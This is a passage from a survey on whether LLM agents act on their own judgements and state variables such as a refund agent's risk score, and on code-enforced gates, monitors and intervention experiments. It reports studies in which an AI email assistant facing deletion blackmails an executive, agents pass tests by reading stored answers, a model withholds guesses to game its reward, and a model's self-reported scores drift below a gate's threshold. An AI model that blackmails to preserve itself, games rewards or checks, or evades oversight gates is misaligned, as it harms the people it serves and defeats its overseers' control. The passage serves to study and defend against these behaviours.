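A further experiment let the label change. Each forbidden scenario had a twin in which the policy permitted the same call. The researchers copied the activations just before the judgement from each twin into the other, making 120 swaps per model. When the label stayed the same, the action barely changed. In Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps changed the label between ALLOW and BLOCK, and these shifted the action preference towards the new label by 0.135 (95% interval 0.117 to 0.152). That is about twice the effect of the action push on Mistral in the table.

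Ten swaps in one model are weak evidence. Only one swap changed the label in Qwen, and none did in Gemma. But a separate test supports the same conclusion in all three models. The researchers wrote the label into the prompt just before the model chose its action. Writing BLOCK instead of ALLOW lowered the preference for the forbidden call by 0.152 in Mistral, 0.132 in Qwen and 0.099 in Gemma. Pushing the judgement activations in the same experiment had an effect of at most about 0.011.

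The written label therefore influenced the model's action much more than the activations that produce such a label. This is probably because the model reads the label as new input when it selects an action. The internal state behind the judgement helps determine which label the model writes, and may have no further role after that.

### What this means for a risk field

The refund agent's "risk: 0.9" is text, so the experiment with the written label is the closest match to it. The weak effect of pushing activations is a reason not to assume that a model which can recognise fraud will act on that recognition without a reminder, but it doesn't suggest that the written risk line has no effect. If a scaffold asks for a risk judgement in one call and leaves the answer out of the next, the model has to recognise the risk again and connect it to the action without that reminder.

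A number is probably a weaker cue than BLOCK, which, like the decisive fields in Jia's experiments, almost names the action to take. Chen and colleagues also measured preferences, so a developer can't use their results to estimate how many payments a written BLOCK would stop. Unlike a rule in code, a written BLOCK can only make a payment less likely.

The position of the text also matters. Zhou and colleagues put the same sentence about a danger in different places. When it appeared in an email on the screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning carried out the harmful action in 58% of runs. When the user's instruction quoted the same email, the rate fell to 14%. With reasoning on, the rates were 16% and 2%. The agent received the on-screen email only as part of an image, so the difference may be smaller for a scaffold that passes everything as text. A developer could test this by moving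 the risk line between the instructions and a tool's output.

The wording of a prompt may also affect whether a model holds back. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026), one model held back in all seven document tasks when the prompt worded a legal restriction as a warning, and in none when it gave the plain facts. However, seven tasks is a very small sample, and the pattern did not hold consistently in a second setting.

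Asking for a fresh judgement just before the action helps only a little. Zhou and colleagues paused agents on the last page before a booking and asked whether it should go ahead. This lowered the rate of harmful bookings by 5 percentage points without reasoning and 12 with it. On harmful tasks, 29% to 45% of the answers were STOP when the relevant fact was on the current page, but only 2% to 14% were when the agent had read it in an email several screens earlier. A refund scaffold that asks "is this safe?" before paying should therefore show the carrier's record and the claim history again with the question.

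## Does the rule have to be enforced in code?

Asking an agent for a fresh judgement just before it acts helps only a little, so a developer might let code act on the judgement instead. The most direct comparison of the two approaches is *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, in which Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents give up on a search tool that has stopped working. The model decided when to give up in some runs, while the scaffold decided in others, using the model's own judgements.

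### A search tool that fails on schedule

The agents answered trivia questions that required combining two facts. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held those facts. An agent could search, look up a keyword or give its answer, and it had eight actions in total. Unanswered questions counted as wrong.

The experimenters controlled when the tool failed. A failed search returned a paragraph from another question, which was almost always useless. They used six schedules: the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or worked twice and then failed for good. An agent that gave up at the first bad result would lose the questions on which the tool recovered, while one that never gave up would run out of actions when the tool didn't recover.

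After each result, the experimenters copied the conversation, asked the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and discarded the copy, so the question couldn't affect the run. They tested seven agents, based on four open Qwen and Llama models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a model trained to search. Every agent whose judgements they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of the models also called a paragraph with a needed fact useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first saw it. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B, at 57%, and Search-R1, which called 89% of all real results useless.

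Few agents acted on these judgements. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching until their actions ran out. Answering at that point would often have worked, because the models remembered some of the answers from training. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions when the scaffold forced it to answer then, but it answered only one of them when the choice was left to it.

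The basic prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or the penalty for not answering, so the agents could reasonably keep searching. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried prompts that mentioned both.

### Comparing runs at the same step

An agent that answers at the deadline can be right as often as one that answers after five useless results, so the success rate doesn't distinguish them. But the first agent wastes every search up to the deadline, and it will stop later if the deadline is extended.

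Comparing how often an agent answers after many failures and after few doesn't solve this, because failures accumulate with time. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action scored 0.50 on such a measure without using the results at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs that had reached the same step:

time-matched contrast = P(answer, if every result so far was useless) − P(answer, if the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful)

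Suppose that after five results, an agent answers in 40 of the 100 runs where it judged all five useless, and in 10 of the 100 runs where it judged the second useful and the last three useless. The contrast is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. An agent that decides only by how many results it has seen answers equally often in both groups and scores 0. The published figures average this difference over decisions made after three to six results.

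A negative contrast means that the agent answers more often when it has found something useful. That can be sensible, and it doesn't prove that the agent ignores useless results. A separate regression distinguished the effect of useless results from that of useful ones. In the unaided models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each further judgement that a result was useless lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points. When code enforced the rule, each one raised it by 15 to 17 points.

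### Telling, showing and enforcing

The table gives the time-matched contrast for five conditions, with the success rate over the six schedules in brackets. The rule in words was an instruction to stop searching and answer after five useless results in a row. For the running count, the scaffold wrote each judgement and the current count into the context, then prompted the model to weigh further searching against answering. Under the enforced rule, once the count reached five, code removed every action except answering.

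| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | −0.11 (19.2%) | −0.02 (26.3%) | −0.06 (44.8%) | −0.07 (50.9%) |
| Action limit stated | −0.18 (32.8%) | −0.10 (31.2%) | −0.20 (46.4%) | 0.00 (58.1%) |
| Rule in words | −0.31 (20.6%) | +0.09 (26.7%) | −0.18 (43.9%) | +0.08 (52.6%) |
| Running count shown | −0.24 (36.0%) | −0.14 (26.6%) | −0.15 (42.6%) | not tested |
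| Rule enforced | +0.33 (23.7%) | +0.37 (32.8%) | +0.33 (47.4%) | +0.33 (57.2%) |

The enforced figures have to be positive, because the code forces an answer in exactly the runs that raise the contrast. A simulated agent that followed the same rule perfectly scored 0.38. It couldn't reach 1 because the average also includes the third and fourth results, after which the rule does nothing. The failure of the running count and the gain in success from enforcement are more informative than the enforced figures.

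The running count is an advisory state variable that was accurate, relevant and up to date. The three models that saw it still didn't stop in response to it, so losing count doesn't explain their behaviour. Of the five conditions, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded most often with the count, but only because it answered early regardless of the evidence. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that the count worked.

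Stating the action limit led the three smaller models to delay their answers until they reached it. When a tool was failing, they gave 51% to 79% of their answers at the last possible action. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 moved their typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth and about doubled their searches, with almost no gain in success. When the rule was enforced, each model's typical answer came at the same action under either limit.

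Stating the rule in words partly worked for two of the four models. The essay-like *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that such instructions become less reliable as they accumulate, because a model given more than twenty rules forgets some of them within a few steps. But the stopping rule was a single sentence, and two models still failed to follow it.

Enforcement raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. To test whether the judgements mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with random ones that were "useless" about as often. For Qwen2.5-7B, random judgements produced 3.4 of the 4.5 points gained, so most of the benefit came from making the agent answer at all. For Qwen3-8B, they produced only 0.5 of the 2.6 points. A crude check of how many words a result shared with the question did about as well as the models' judgements. The scaffold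 needed a reasonably accurate signal, but it didn't have to come from the model.

These results fit two earlier ones. In RiskEval, applying a fixed rule to models' stated confidence improved the scores of all ten models. In Somov and colleagues' study, models followed edited structures much more consistently when a tool applied the last step.

### When words are enough

On 200 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 66.3% when a sentence in the prompt stated the action limit and a 0.05-point deduction per search, compared with 61.1% when the rule was enforced in code. Some of the difference may come from fixes to formatting errors that only the later runs included. With the deduction stated, Haiku answered nearly every question regardless of the evidence. That policy works well in a trivia game, but it would be risky in a refund agent, which might settle every claim quickly to save on searches.

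Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence without enforcement. The experimenters had not saved most of its judgements, so they compared runs in which the tool had failed from the start with runs in which it had failed from the third result. At the same step, Sonnet's probability of answering was 0.12 higher when the tool had failed from the start (95% interval 0.05 to 0.18). With the rule enforced, this difference was between 0.08 and 0.19 for the open models, so Sonnet's response was not small. But without enforcement, Sonnet still ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule had fired when enforced. Enforcement raised its success rate with a permanently failing tool from 40% to 51%, but its gain of 2.2 points over all six schedules could be chance. Sonnet had the highest success rate of the seven agents, so stronger models may need enforcement less.

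Smaller models can also act on a useless result when they have an easy alternative. When given a second, slower search tool, Qwen3-8B switched to it by the fourth action on 73% of the questions where the first tool kept failing, and Qwen3-32B did so on 95%. They usually switched after a single useless result. They therefore had more trouble deciding to stop searching than using the judgement.

The main pattern held on 300 new questions, for which Zhang and colleagues had chosen the contrast as their main measure in advance. In all 14 planned tests, combining a stated action limit with the enforced rule was no worse than using either alone, within a margin of 5 points. The combination raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate to 37.5%. This supports Baracaldo's advice that describing the rule in the prompt helps guide the model, as long as nobody mistakes the description for enforcement.

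### Making a plan or a risk score binding

A limit on repetitions is the easiest rule to enforce. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared two similar loops in which one coding agent writes and another reviews. Code enforced the limits in one loop, while the other had them only in the prompt. Agents in the second loop often exceeded them, in one case reaching 67 iterations against a limit of 30. The two loops ran on different software, so differences in efficiency may have other causes, but a counter in code would have stopped that run at 30.

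Plans are harder to enforce because code has to control how the agent works as well as when it stops. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents choose one of four planning methods: follow a fixed plan, revise the plan after each step, divide the task into subgoals, or try several plans and keep the best result. In the advisory version, the plan went into the prompt of an ordinary agent. In the enforced version, code sent the task to a separate program built for the chosen method.

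The plan had limited influence when it was only text. On three of the four benchmarks, agents carried out its steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. They followed long plans least often, and on household tasks they almost never followed a plan of more than seven steps in order. These rates are rough because the automatic checker agreed only weakly with human annotators, who agreed just as weakly with each other.

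The paper's most prominent gain, from 48% to 92% success on the household tasks with DeepSeek-V4, comes from using the several-plans method on every task, whatever the agent chose, so it is not the effect of enforcing the agent's choice. That method also gets more than one attempt. When code followed the agent's choice, success was 72%. On WebArena's website tasks, following the choice gave 46.0%, slightly below the 47.2% for a plan in the prompt. A single fixed method beat the agent's choices in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The router made the variable determine which method ran, but the models often chose a poor method.

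CASEL, which scores a tool call by its chance of error times its potential harm, enforces a graded response instead of a single block. Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the search experiment) simulated tasks of 20 actions each. A gate that considered only the chance of error let a seriously harmful action through in 14.75% of tasks. CASEL reduced this to 7.02% with the same amount of computation, but task success fell from 48.8% to 47.0%, and 8.7% of actions went to a human. A simpler gate that ranked calls by the risk score let serious harm through in slightly fewer tasks, 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a human.

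The simulation used assumed values for how well each safeguard works, for example that human approval removes 96% of errors. Its results can therefore rank ways of allocating checks, but can't predict how much harm a real agent would do. The gate also depended on accurate inputs. Halving the simulated estimates of error raised the share of tasks with serious harm from 7.02% to 16.6%, and halving the estimates of harm raised it to 18.8%.

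### A gate inherits the errors of its input

If the risk score for an obvious fraud is wrongly 0.6, the refund agent's 0.7 rule lets the payment through, whereas an agent that treats the score only as advice might have escalated the case based on the facts.

A model's stated confidence can be a particularly bad input to a rule. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) studied a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another, and capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces it had given at least a 0.5 probability of being royal, and only one of those pieces was royal (0 of 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in the second). A scaffold that allowed an attack whenever the model was at least half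 sure would have allowed all 62 captures.

This is an extreme case. Another benchmark had already ranked the same model the worst calibrated of fifteen. Four other configurations were right in 2 of 14, 7 of 24, 4 of 10 and 4 of 8 such captures. Captures are also a skewed sample, because a piece that is easy to take is less likely to be the royal one. Identifying the royal piece may have been nearly impossible, since none of the predictors Joshi tried reliably beat an even guess. But when a model has no way to identify the piece, it should output a low probability, and a gate on confidence depends on that.

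Wording can also shift a self-reported value while the situation stays the same. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models a data-entry task that rejected every submission. With each tool call, the model had to rate its distress from 1 to 7. One available tool was described as relieving strain and returning the system to a neutral state, but it did nothing. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none of them ever completed the task.

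A neutral status-check tool produced smaller drops in the ratings, and none at all in Claude Opus 4.5. When the tool kept its soothing description but gave a neutral reply, the effect stayed intact, with an average drop of 1.29 points. In two of the four models, an explicit instruction to rate only the task's outcomes did not suppress the effect. Szeider's experiment doesn't show whether the ratings track an internal state that words can change or never tracked one at all.

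The two explanations have the same consequence for a gate. Suppose a scaffold calls a human whenever the rating reaches 5. In one of Szeider's examples, Opus rated itself 5 ("frustrated") before using the tool and 3 ("cautiously optimistic") afterwards. The scaffold would have cancelled the call even though the agent was as stuck as before. The experiment didn't measure confidence or risk scores, but a developer can test them the same way, by adding a reassuring sentence with no new facts and checking whether the score changes.

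### Reading records instead of self-reports

Gates can avoid this problem by checking facts that the model doesn't write. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four such gates on an airline's booking system. The system would carry out any correctly formatted request, including cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. Before each change, a gate looked up the booking in the database and compared the request with one policy rule. The gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0% for GPT-4o mini, and the gain appeared again in a larger set of new runs. For GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test that wasn't repeated.

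Almost all of the gain for GPT-4o mini came from the gate on cancellations, which fired 161 times and was right every time. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. Both were deterministic code, so the fact that a rule is applied consistently is little evidence that it is a good rule. Blocking a bad action also doesn't ensure that the agent takes a good one instead. On the tasks where gates fired, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so about two-thirds of runs still failed.

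Writing the rules by hand is slow. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn a written policy into gates that read only tool results and the user's messages. On the same airline tasks, with a different model, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). The number of permitted changes fell only slightly, from 119 to 113, so the gates mostly removed violations rather than legitimate work.

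They achieved this only after automatic checks had repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules. One rule, meant to make customers log in first, blocked the two tools that perform the login, so no conversation could have got past it. In a separate development domain, one rule refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs that had completed their tasks. A model given the instruction "log in first" would treat logging in as allowed, but code applies the rule exactly as the compiler translated it.

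Even a sensible rule can allow harmful actions and block legitimate ones. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues' gate allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. This stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule permits. The gate also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only on the bill. Without any attack, the agent's success rate was 79.2% without the gate and 70.8% with it, though with 16 tasks this could be chance. Yu and colleagues cite a similar drop for CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from. Agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

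The search experiment shows more clearly how much a rigid rule can hurt performance. Its threshold of five failures suited tools that recovered after at most three. When Zhang and colleagues made the tool recover after exactly five, the rule forced an answer just before the tool would have worked again. Success fell from 41.0% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.7% to 29.0% for Qwen3-32B. The unaided agents succeeded more often because they kept trying the tool, although they had no good reason to.

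### Learning to write values that pass

A gate can also change the values it reads if anyone trains or tunes the agent behind it. Suppose the shop trains its refund agent with a reward of 1 for each claim it settles and 0 for each one it escalates, and the model writes its own risk score. On a doubtful claim, a score of 0.8 earns nothing and a score of 0.6 earns the reward, so training favours the lower score. Scores could drift below the threshold without the model intending to deceive anyone. The rule would still fire on every score above 0.7, but fewer fraudulent claims would score that high.

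None of the studies here trained an agent behind such a gate, but related cases make the drift plausible. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small Qwen model rewarded according to its stated confidence. By the end of training, it withheld educated guesses because that earned more reward, and most of its confidence values had settled at 70. A threshold can't separate safe cases from risky ones that have the same value.

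Tuning the prompts can have a similar effect without any change to the model. Besides the grader whose broken prompt was promoted, Wahi reports agents that passed every test by reading stored answers left in their environment, although their true success rate was 68%. Wahi's remedy is to separate the roles so that no component both proposes and applies a change.

For the refund agent, the same separation means that code calculates the risk score from the carrier's record and the claim history, and the model can't change the score. If a judgement needs a model, such as assessing the tone of a customer's message, a separate model that isn't rewarded for settling claims could make it. The developer can also watch for drift by rescoring a fixed set of old claims after every round of training. If their scores start to cluster just below 0.7 although the facts are the same, the agent has begun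 to adapt to the gate.

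## Can the intervention itself mislead?

The refund agent may ignore an edited risk score only because the edit made the value look wrong, and a developer may then wrongly conclude that the agent never uses the score. An edit can also cause the opposite mistake by making an agent react to a line that normally has no influence. A developer can add controls to the test for most of these problems.

### Edits that look like mistakes

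Reasoning models are good at recovering from errors and irrelevant text inserted into their reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, cut off the reasoning of nine open models at five points, altered it in one of seven ways and let each model continue. The alterations included a wrong step, an invented fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. On problems that all nine models could solve, they usually still reached the right answer, often after an expression of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". Some alterations made the reasoning more than 200% longer, so an experimenter who looked only at the answers might wrongly conclude that they had no influence.

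Macar and colleagues measured how much the source of an inserted sentence matters. In their main scenario, an AI email assistant learns that a company plans to delete it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In some runs, the assistant blackmails the executive. The researchers inserted sentences that might prevent this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For comparison, they also inserted resampled sentences, which the model itself had produced at that point. The table shows what the model wrote immediately after the insertions, as a percentage of insertions, for this scenario and one about whistleblowing.

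| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 |
| Same model, different run | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. The final decisions differed more. Sentences from the first three sources barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while resampled sentences reduced them by up to 100%.

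Resampled sentences may also have worked better because they were more specific. One handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this," while a resampled one, "However, that's speculative," cast doubt on the idea the model had just proposed. The comparison therefore varied the sentence's relevance as well as its plausibility. Hand edits don't always understate a sentence's influence, as results on maths problems were mixed. Resampled sentences had no immediate effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones, although their average effect was slightly larger (3.84 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5).

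*Causal Agent Replay* extends resampling to whole agent steps by drawing a new step from the same model and measuring how the outcomes shift. A developer can do something similar with a state variable if a model writes it. Suppose a scoring model rates one ambiguous refund claim 200 times, writing a score and a short note each time. It gives 0.8 in 120 runs and 0.4 in the other 80. The refund agent escalates the claim in 90 of the 120 runs (75%) and 44 of the 80 (55%). The score and its note together have an effect of 20 percentage points on the escalation rate, measured with values the system produced itself.

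If the scaffold passed on only the number, a resampled 0.4 and a hand-edited 0.4 would create the same prompt. Resampling would still show that 0.4 is a normal score for this claim and 0.2 is not. When code calculates the score from the facts, the same claim always gets the same score, so there is nothing to resample. The developer can then limit the edits to scores the code has given to similar claims.

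But an unnatural edit is sometimes the right test, because an employee who overrides the risk score also creates a prompt in which the score contradicts the facts. If the agent treats the override as a mistake, the test has revealed a real limit on the employee's control. Telling the agent to trust the edited value may not remove this limit, since such instructions had mixed effects in Somov and colleagues' study.

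### Backup routes

In the earlier example, removing the risk line changed nothing because an internal note carried the same information. It is harder to find out which of two such fields an agent relies on. Suppose the refund agent sees a risk score and a separate flag from an outside fraud database, and either one is enough to make it escalate. The agent would escalate this many of 100 claims on which both indicate fraud:

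| | Flag present | Flag removed |
|---|---|---|
| Score present | 100 | 100 |
| Score removed | 100 | 0 |

Removing either field changes nothing, but removing both changes every decision, so the developer has to test them together.

Even all four results leave open which field the agent uses when both are present. Three different agents would produce the same table. They differ only when the fields disagree:

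| How the agent decides | Score low, flag on | Score high, flag off |
|---|---|---|
| Escalates if either field indicates fraud | Escalates | Escalates |
| Uses the score, and the flag only if the score is missing | Pays | Escalates |
| Uses the flag, and the score only if the flag is missing | Escalates | Pays |

To find out which field takes priority, an experimenter has to make the two fields disagree, but the disagreement may itself make the agent suspicious. Changing both fields to indicate an honest claim avoids the contradiction. This test can show that the fields jointly steer the agent, but not how much each contributes.

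Kang and colleagues measured a backup of this kind in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, while it added three-digit numbers. Its reasoning about 111 + 435 includes the steps "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541", so 511 appears twice. If the experimenter changes 511 to 611, a model that relies on it should write 641 next. Across 256 sums, the model followed the edit in 9.4% of cases when only the first copy was changed, 21.1% when only the second was, and 100% when both were. A researcher who edited just one copy would have underestimated how much the next step depended on the number.

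*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses a similar control. It adds small random errors to the numbers in the surrounding reasoning as well as to those in the step being tested. If a step matters only when the surrounding numbers are unreliable, those numbers were acting as its backup. The equivalent for the refund agent is to test the score with the usual case facts and again with uninformative ones.

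A model can also restore what an experimenter removes, for example by working out from the claim history that a case is suspicious and writing that in its notes. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the reasoning. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to eliminate, and removing them had a larger effect. After only one round of removal, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

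The result for plans is partly circular, because the researchers analysed only runs in which the removed idea never returned. A run that never again contains a plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail. The result for self-preservation is more convincing, because this selection would tend to exaggerate an effect and the researchers still found almost none.

### When an edit changes what the model relies on

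Kang and colleagues tested whether the 21.1% figure from the addition experiment described how the model normally works. They controlled the model's attention pattern, which determines how strongly the processing of each word draws on earlier words. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other sums without edits, then forced the model to use these patterns while it read the edited sums. The model then followed the edit in 73.3% of cases. With patterns recorded from edited sums, it did so in only 14.7%, so fixing the attention pattern doesn't in itself explain the rise.

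The model therefore seems to use the number in ordinary runs but to rely more on other sources, probably including the original sum, when the number looks wrong. The edit thus weakened the dependence it was meant to measure. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after an edit, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand and carried it through to the final answer in only 2.

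This is strong evidence that an intervention can change the relation it tests, but it comes mainly from one step of one simple task. At the step where the model copies its final sum, fixing the attention pattern made the model less likely to follow the edit. When both copies of the number changed, the model followed the edit without that fix, which suggests that it was reacting to the contradiction in the text, not to tampering as such. For a state variable, the best response is usually to make the edit consistent by changing every copy of the score and any note that repeats it.

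An intervention can also create an effect that doesn't occur in ordinary runs. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers changed part of a network that normally had no influence, and the change activated a dormant pathway to the output.

A sham control could do the same in a prompt. Suppose the refund agent escalates 60 of 100 claims with "risk: 0.9" and 60 with "risk: 0.2", but 75 with "risk: ####" because the garbled line looks like a system fault. Comparing 0.9 with the garbled line would suggest that the score prevents 15 escalations, even though changing the score from 0.9 to 0.2 makes no difference.

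The main comparison should therefore be between two values that the agent sees in normal use, with the garbled line as an extra condition. Another useful control is an equally obvious contradiction unrelated to fraud, such as a delivery date paired with the wrong day of the week. If the agent becomes just as cautious, it is probably reacting to inconsistency in general.

### Models that notice the change

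A model that recognises an edit might change its behaviour because it suspects a test. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They first found harmless preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as choosing indie games over blockbusters. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's earlier output and asked the model whether it had written all of that output.

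Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text appeared, and raised no false alarms. Under the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of the changes to its reasoning. Models rarely commented on such changes unless asked about them. In a separate test of 14 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did so when the researchers asked only for a continuation.

Detecting inserted text was largely separate from resisting it. When the inserted text was the start of an answer, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged it but went along with it in 28% of cases. When the text was a complete earlier answer, the model returned to its original preference without flagging anything in 28% of cases, and flagged the text but went along with it in only 4%. Asking an agent whether it noticed an edit is therefore a poor way to check whether the edit distorted the result.

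An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected detection, while text that contradicted the model's preference mainly affected resistance. Technical errors can also reveal an edit. One evaluation tool added hidden tags when it reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned the text. This is another reason to save and reload unedited runs in the same way as edited ones.

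Smooth edits are much harder to spot. The four open models that Napa and colleagues tested detected changes to their reasoning no better than chance when the prompt didn't warn them. On one set of questions, even when told that one step had changed, the models located a deleted or paraphrased step only a few percent of the time, compared with 42.5% to 89.5% for an irrelevant inserted step. They were also about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own, so they were probably detecting oddities rather than recognising their own work.

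An edit to the refund agent's risk line changes neither the author nor the style, so the model can detect it only if the new value conflicts with the facts of the case. The model writes its own plans, notes and self-ratings, so it may also notice when an edit to these doesn't match how it writes. The safest replacement is text that the same model wrote in another run on a similar case.

Researchers have also tested whether models notice changes to their activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, told two large open models that an experimenter might inject a "thought" and then pushed their activations towards a concept such as bread. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its intelligible replies, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one,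 but there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

The models seldom identified the injected concept. Qwen named it correctly in at most 13.9% of replies at any layer, and about three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". This is less worrying for an experimenter than if the models had identified the exact change, because a model that detects only that something is unusual can't easily correct for it.

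Some of the reports may not reflect detection. At one setting, the altered Qwen also claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of replies, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Reports of injected thoughts were more common than either, so a general tendency to answer yes doesn't explain all of them. But a strong push on a model's activations can clearly disturb answers unrelated to the concept. An experiment that pushes a model towards "low confidence" should therefore include a random push of the same size, as Chen and colleagues' experiments on judgement and action did.

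### Can a cheaper signal replace the intervention?

If interventions are this hard to interpret, a developer might instead ask another model which parts of a run mattered, or look at the agent's confidence. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Heady Zhang tested shortcuts like these on 50 runs of Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld's simulated household tasks.

To measure how much each step mattered, Zhang returned to that step and repeated the original action at least three times, continuing to the end of the task each time. Zhang then had the same model suggest four different actions and tried each of those at least three times. The effect of the step was

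effect = success rate with the original action − success rate with the alternatives

If the original action led to success in 2 of 3 replays and the alternatives in 4 of 12, the effect was 2/3 − 4/12 = 0.33. Of the 1,768 steps with four alternatives to test, 30.5% had a nonzero effect.

Zhang compared these effects with three signals:

- A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each step. The typical correlation between its scores and the measured effects within a run was 0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1.
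- A log-probability ratio measured how much more likely the agent found its action once it knew how the task ended. The typical correlation was 0.02.
- The agent's confidence was its own probability for the action. The 13.1% of steps with the lowest confidence included only 11.9% of the steps with a measured effect, so a random selection would have done about as well.

Neither correlation was distinguishable from those obtained by shuffling the scores among the steps of each run. The judge gave some information about direction, agreeing with the replays in 84 of 139 comparisons, but this didn't help to find the steps that mattered.

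Confidence fails partly because an agent can be most confident when it is stuck. In one run, the agent tried four times in a row to take the same cloth from a toilet. Its confidence exceeded 0.9999 at three of these steps, but the measured effects of those three steps were 0.33, −0.17 and 0.25. The log-probability ratio has a similar weakness because it mostly reflected how predictable the action was, with a typical correlation of 0.75.

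Noise in the measured effects could hide a weak relationship. Zhang counted a step as important whenever its measured effect was not exactly zero. If an agent had an even chance of success whatever it did next, three replays and twelve alternatives would still produce different success rates about 91% of the time. Most steps were less uncertain than this, since every replay of the original action had the same outcome at 86% of them. But a measured effect of zero is also imprecise. At 1,184 steps, every attempt failed, which rules out only effects larger than about 0.63.

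The audit therefore gives stronger evidence that developers shouldn't rely on these signals than that the signals contain no useful information. It used one simulated environment, and it tested the judge and the confidence signal with only one small agent. It also measured the importance of steps, not of state variables. Still, a developer who wants to use a judge's scores instead of interventions should first compare those scores with the results of interventions on the same agent.

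Testing one variable can also take much less compute than testing every step. Zhang needed 20,538 replays for 50 runs. Testing the refund agent's score on 200 claims with five settings takes 1,000 runs.

### What a result can still establish

Suppose changing the score between two values that the scaffold gives to similar claims shifts the refund agent's action in the expected direction, while irrelevant changes have little effect. This shows that the agent can use the score's content under those conditions. The evidence is stronger if natural variation in the score has a similar effect. Neither result shows how many everyday decisions depend on the score, because the score and the facts usually support the same decision.

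If the action doesn't change, the developer can conclude that changing this field alone has no effect larger than the interval allows. This result helps predict what a similar override would do on similar claims, but it doesn't show that the score is unused or safe to delete, since a backup may have replaced it or the agent may have rejected the edit. To test whether the agent uses the information, the developer would also have to change the copies, the notes and any other fields that contain it. If the action changes only then, the agent uses the information but doesn't need that particular field.

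Neither result shows how the model processed the score, and neither automatically applies to another model or a reworded prompt. An experimenter also can't observe how the agent in an unedited run would have responded to an edit. Scores that vary by chance come closest to showing this, because nobody has to intervene, but they cover only the values the scoring model happens to produce.

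## What a safety case can claim about a state variable

Suppose the shop wants to let the refund agent pay claims without supervision, and the developer assures the managers that "the refund agent escalates whenever the case is dangerous". Experiments on the risk score can support only part of this claim. The developer needs a safety case to defend all of it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

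### Claims, arguments and evidence

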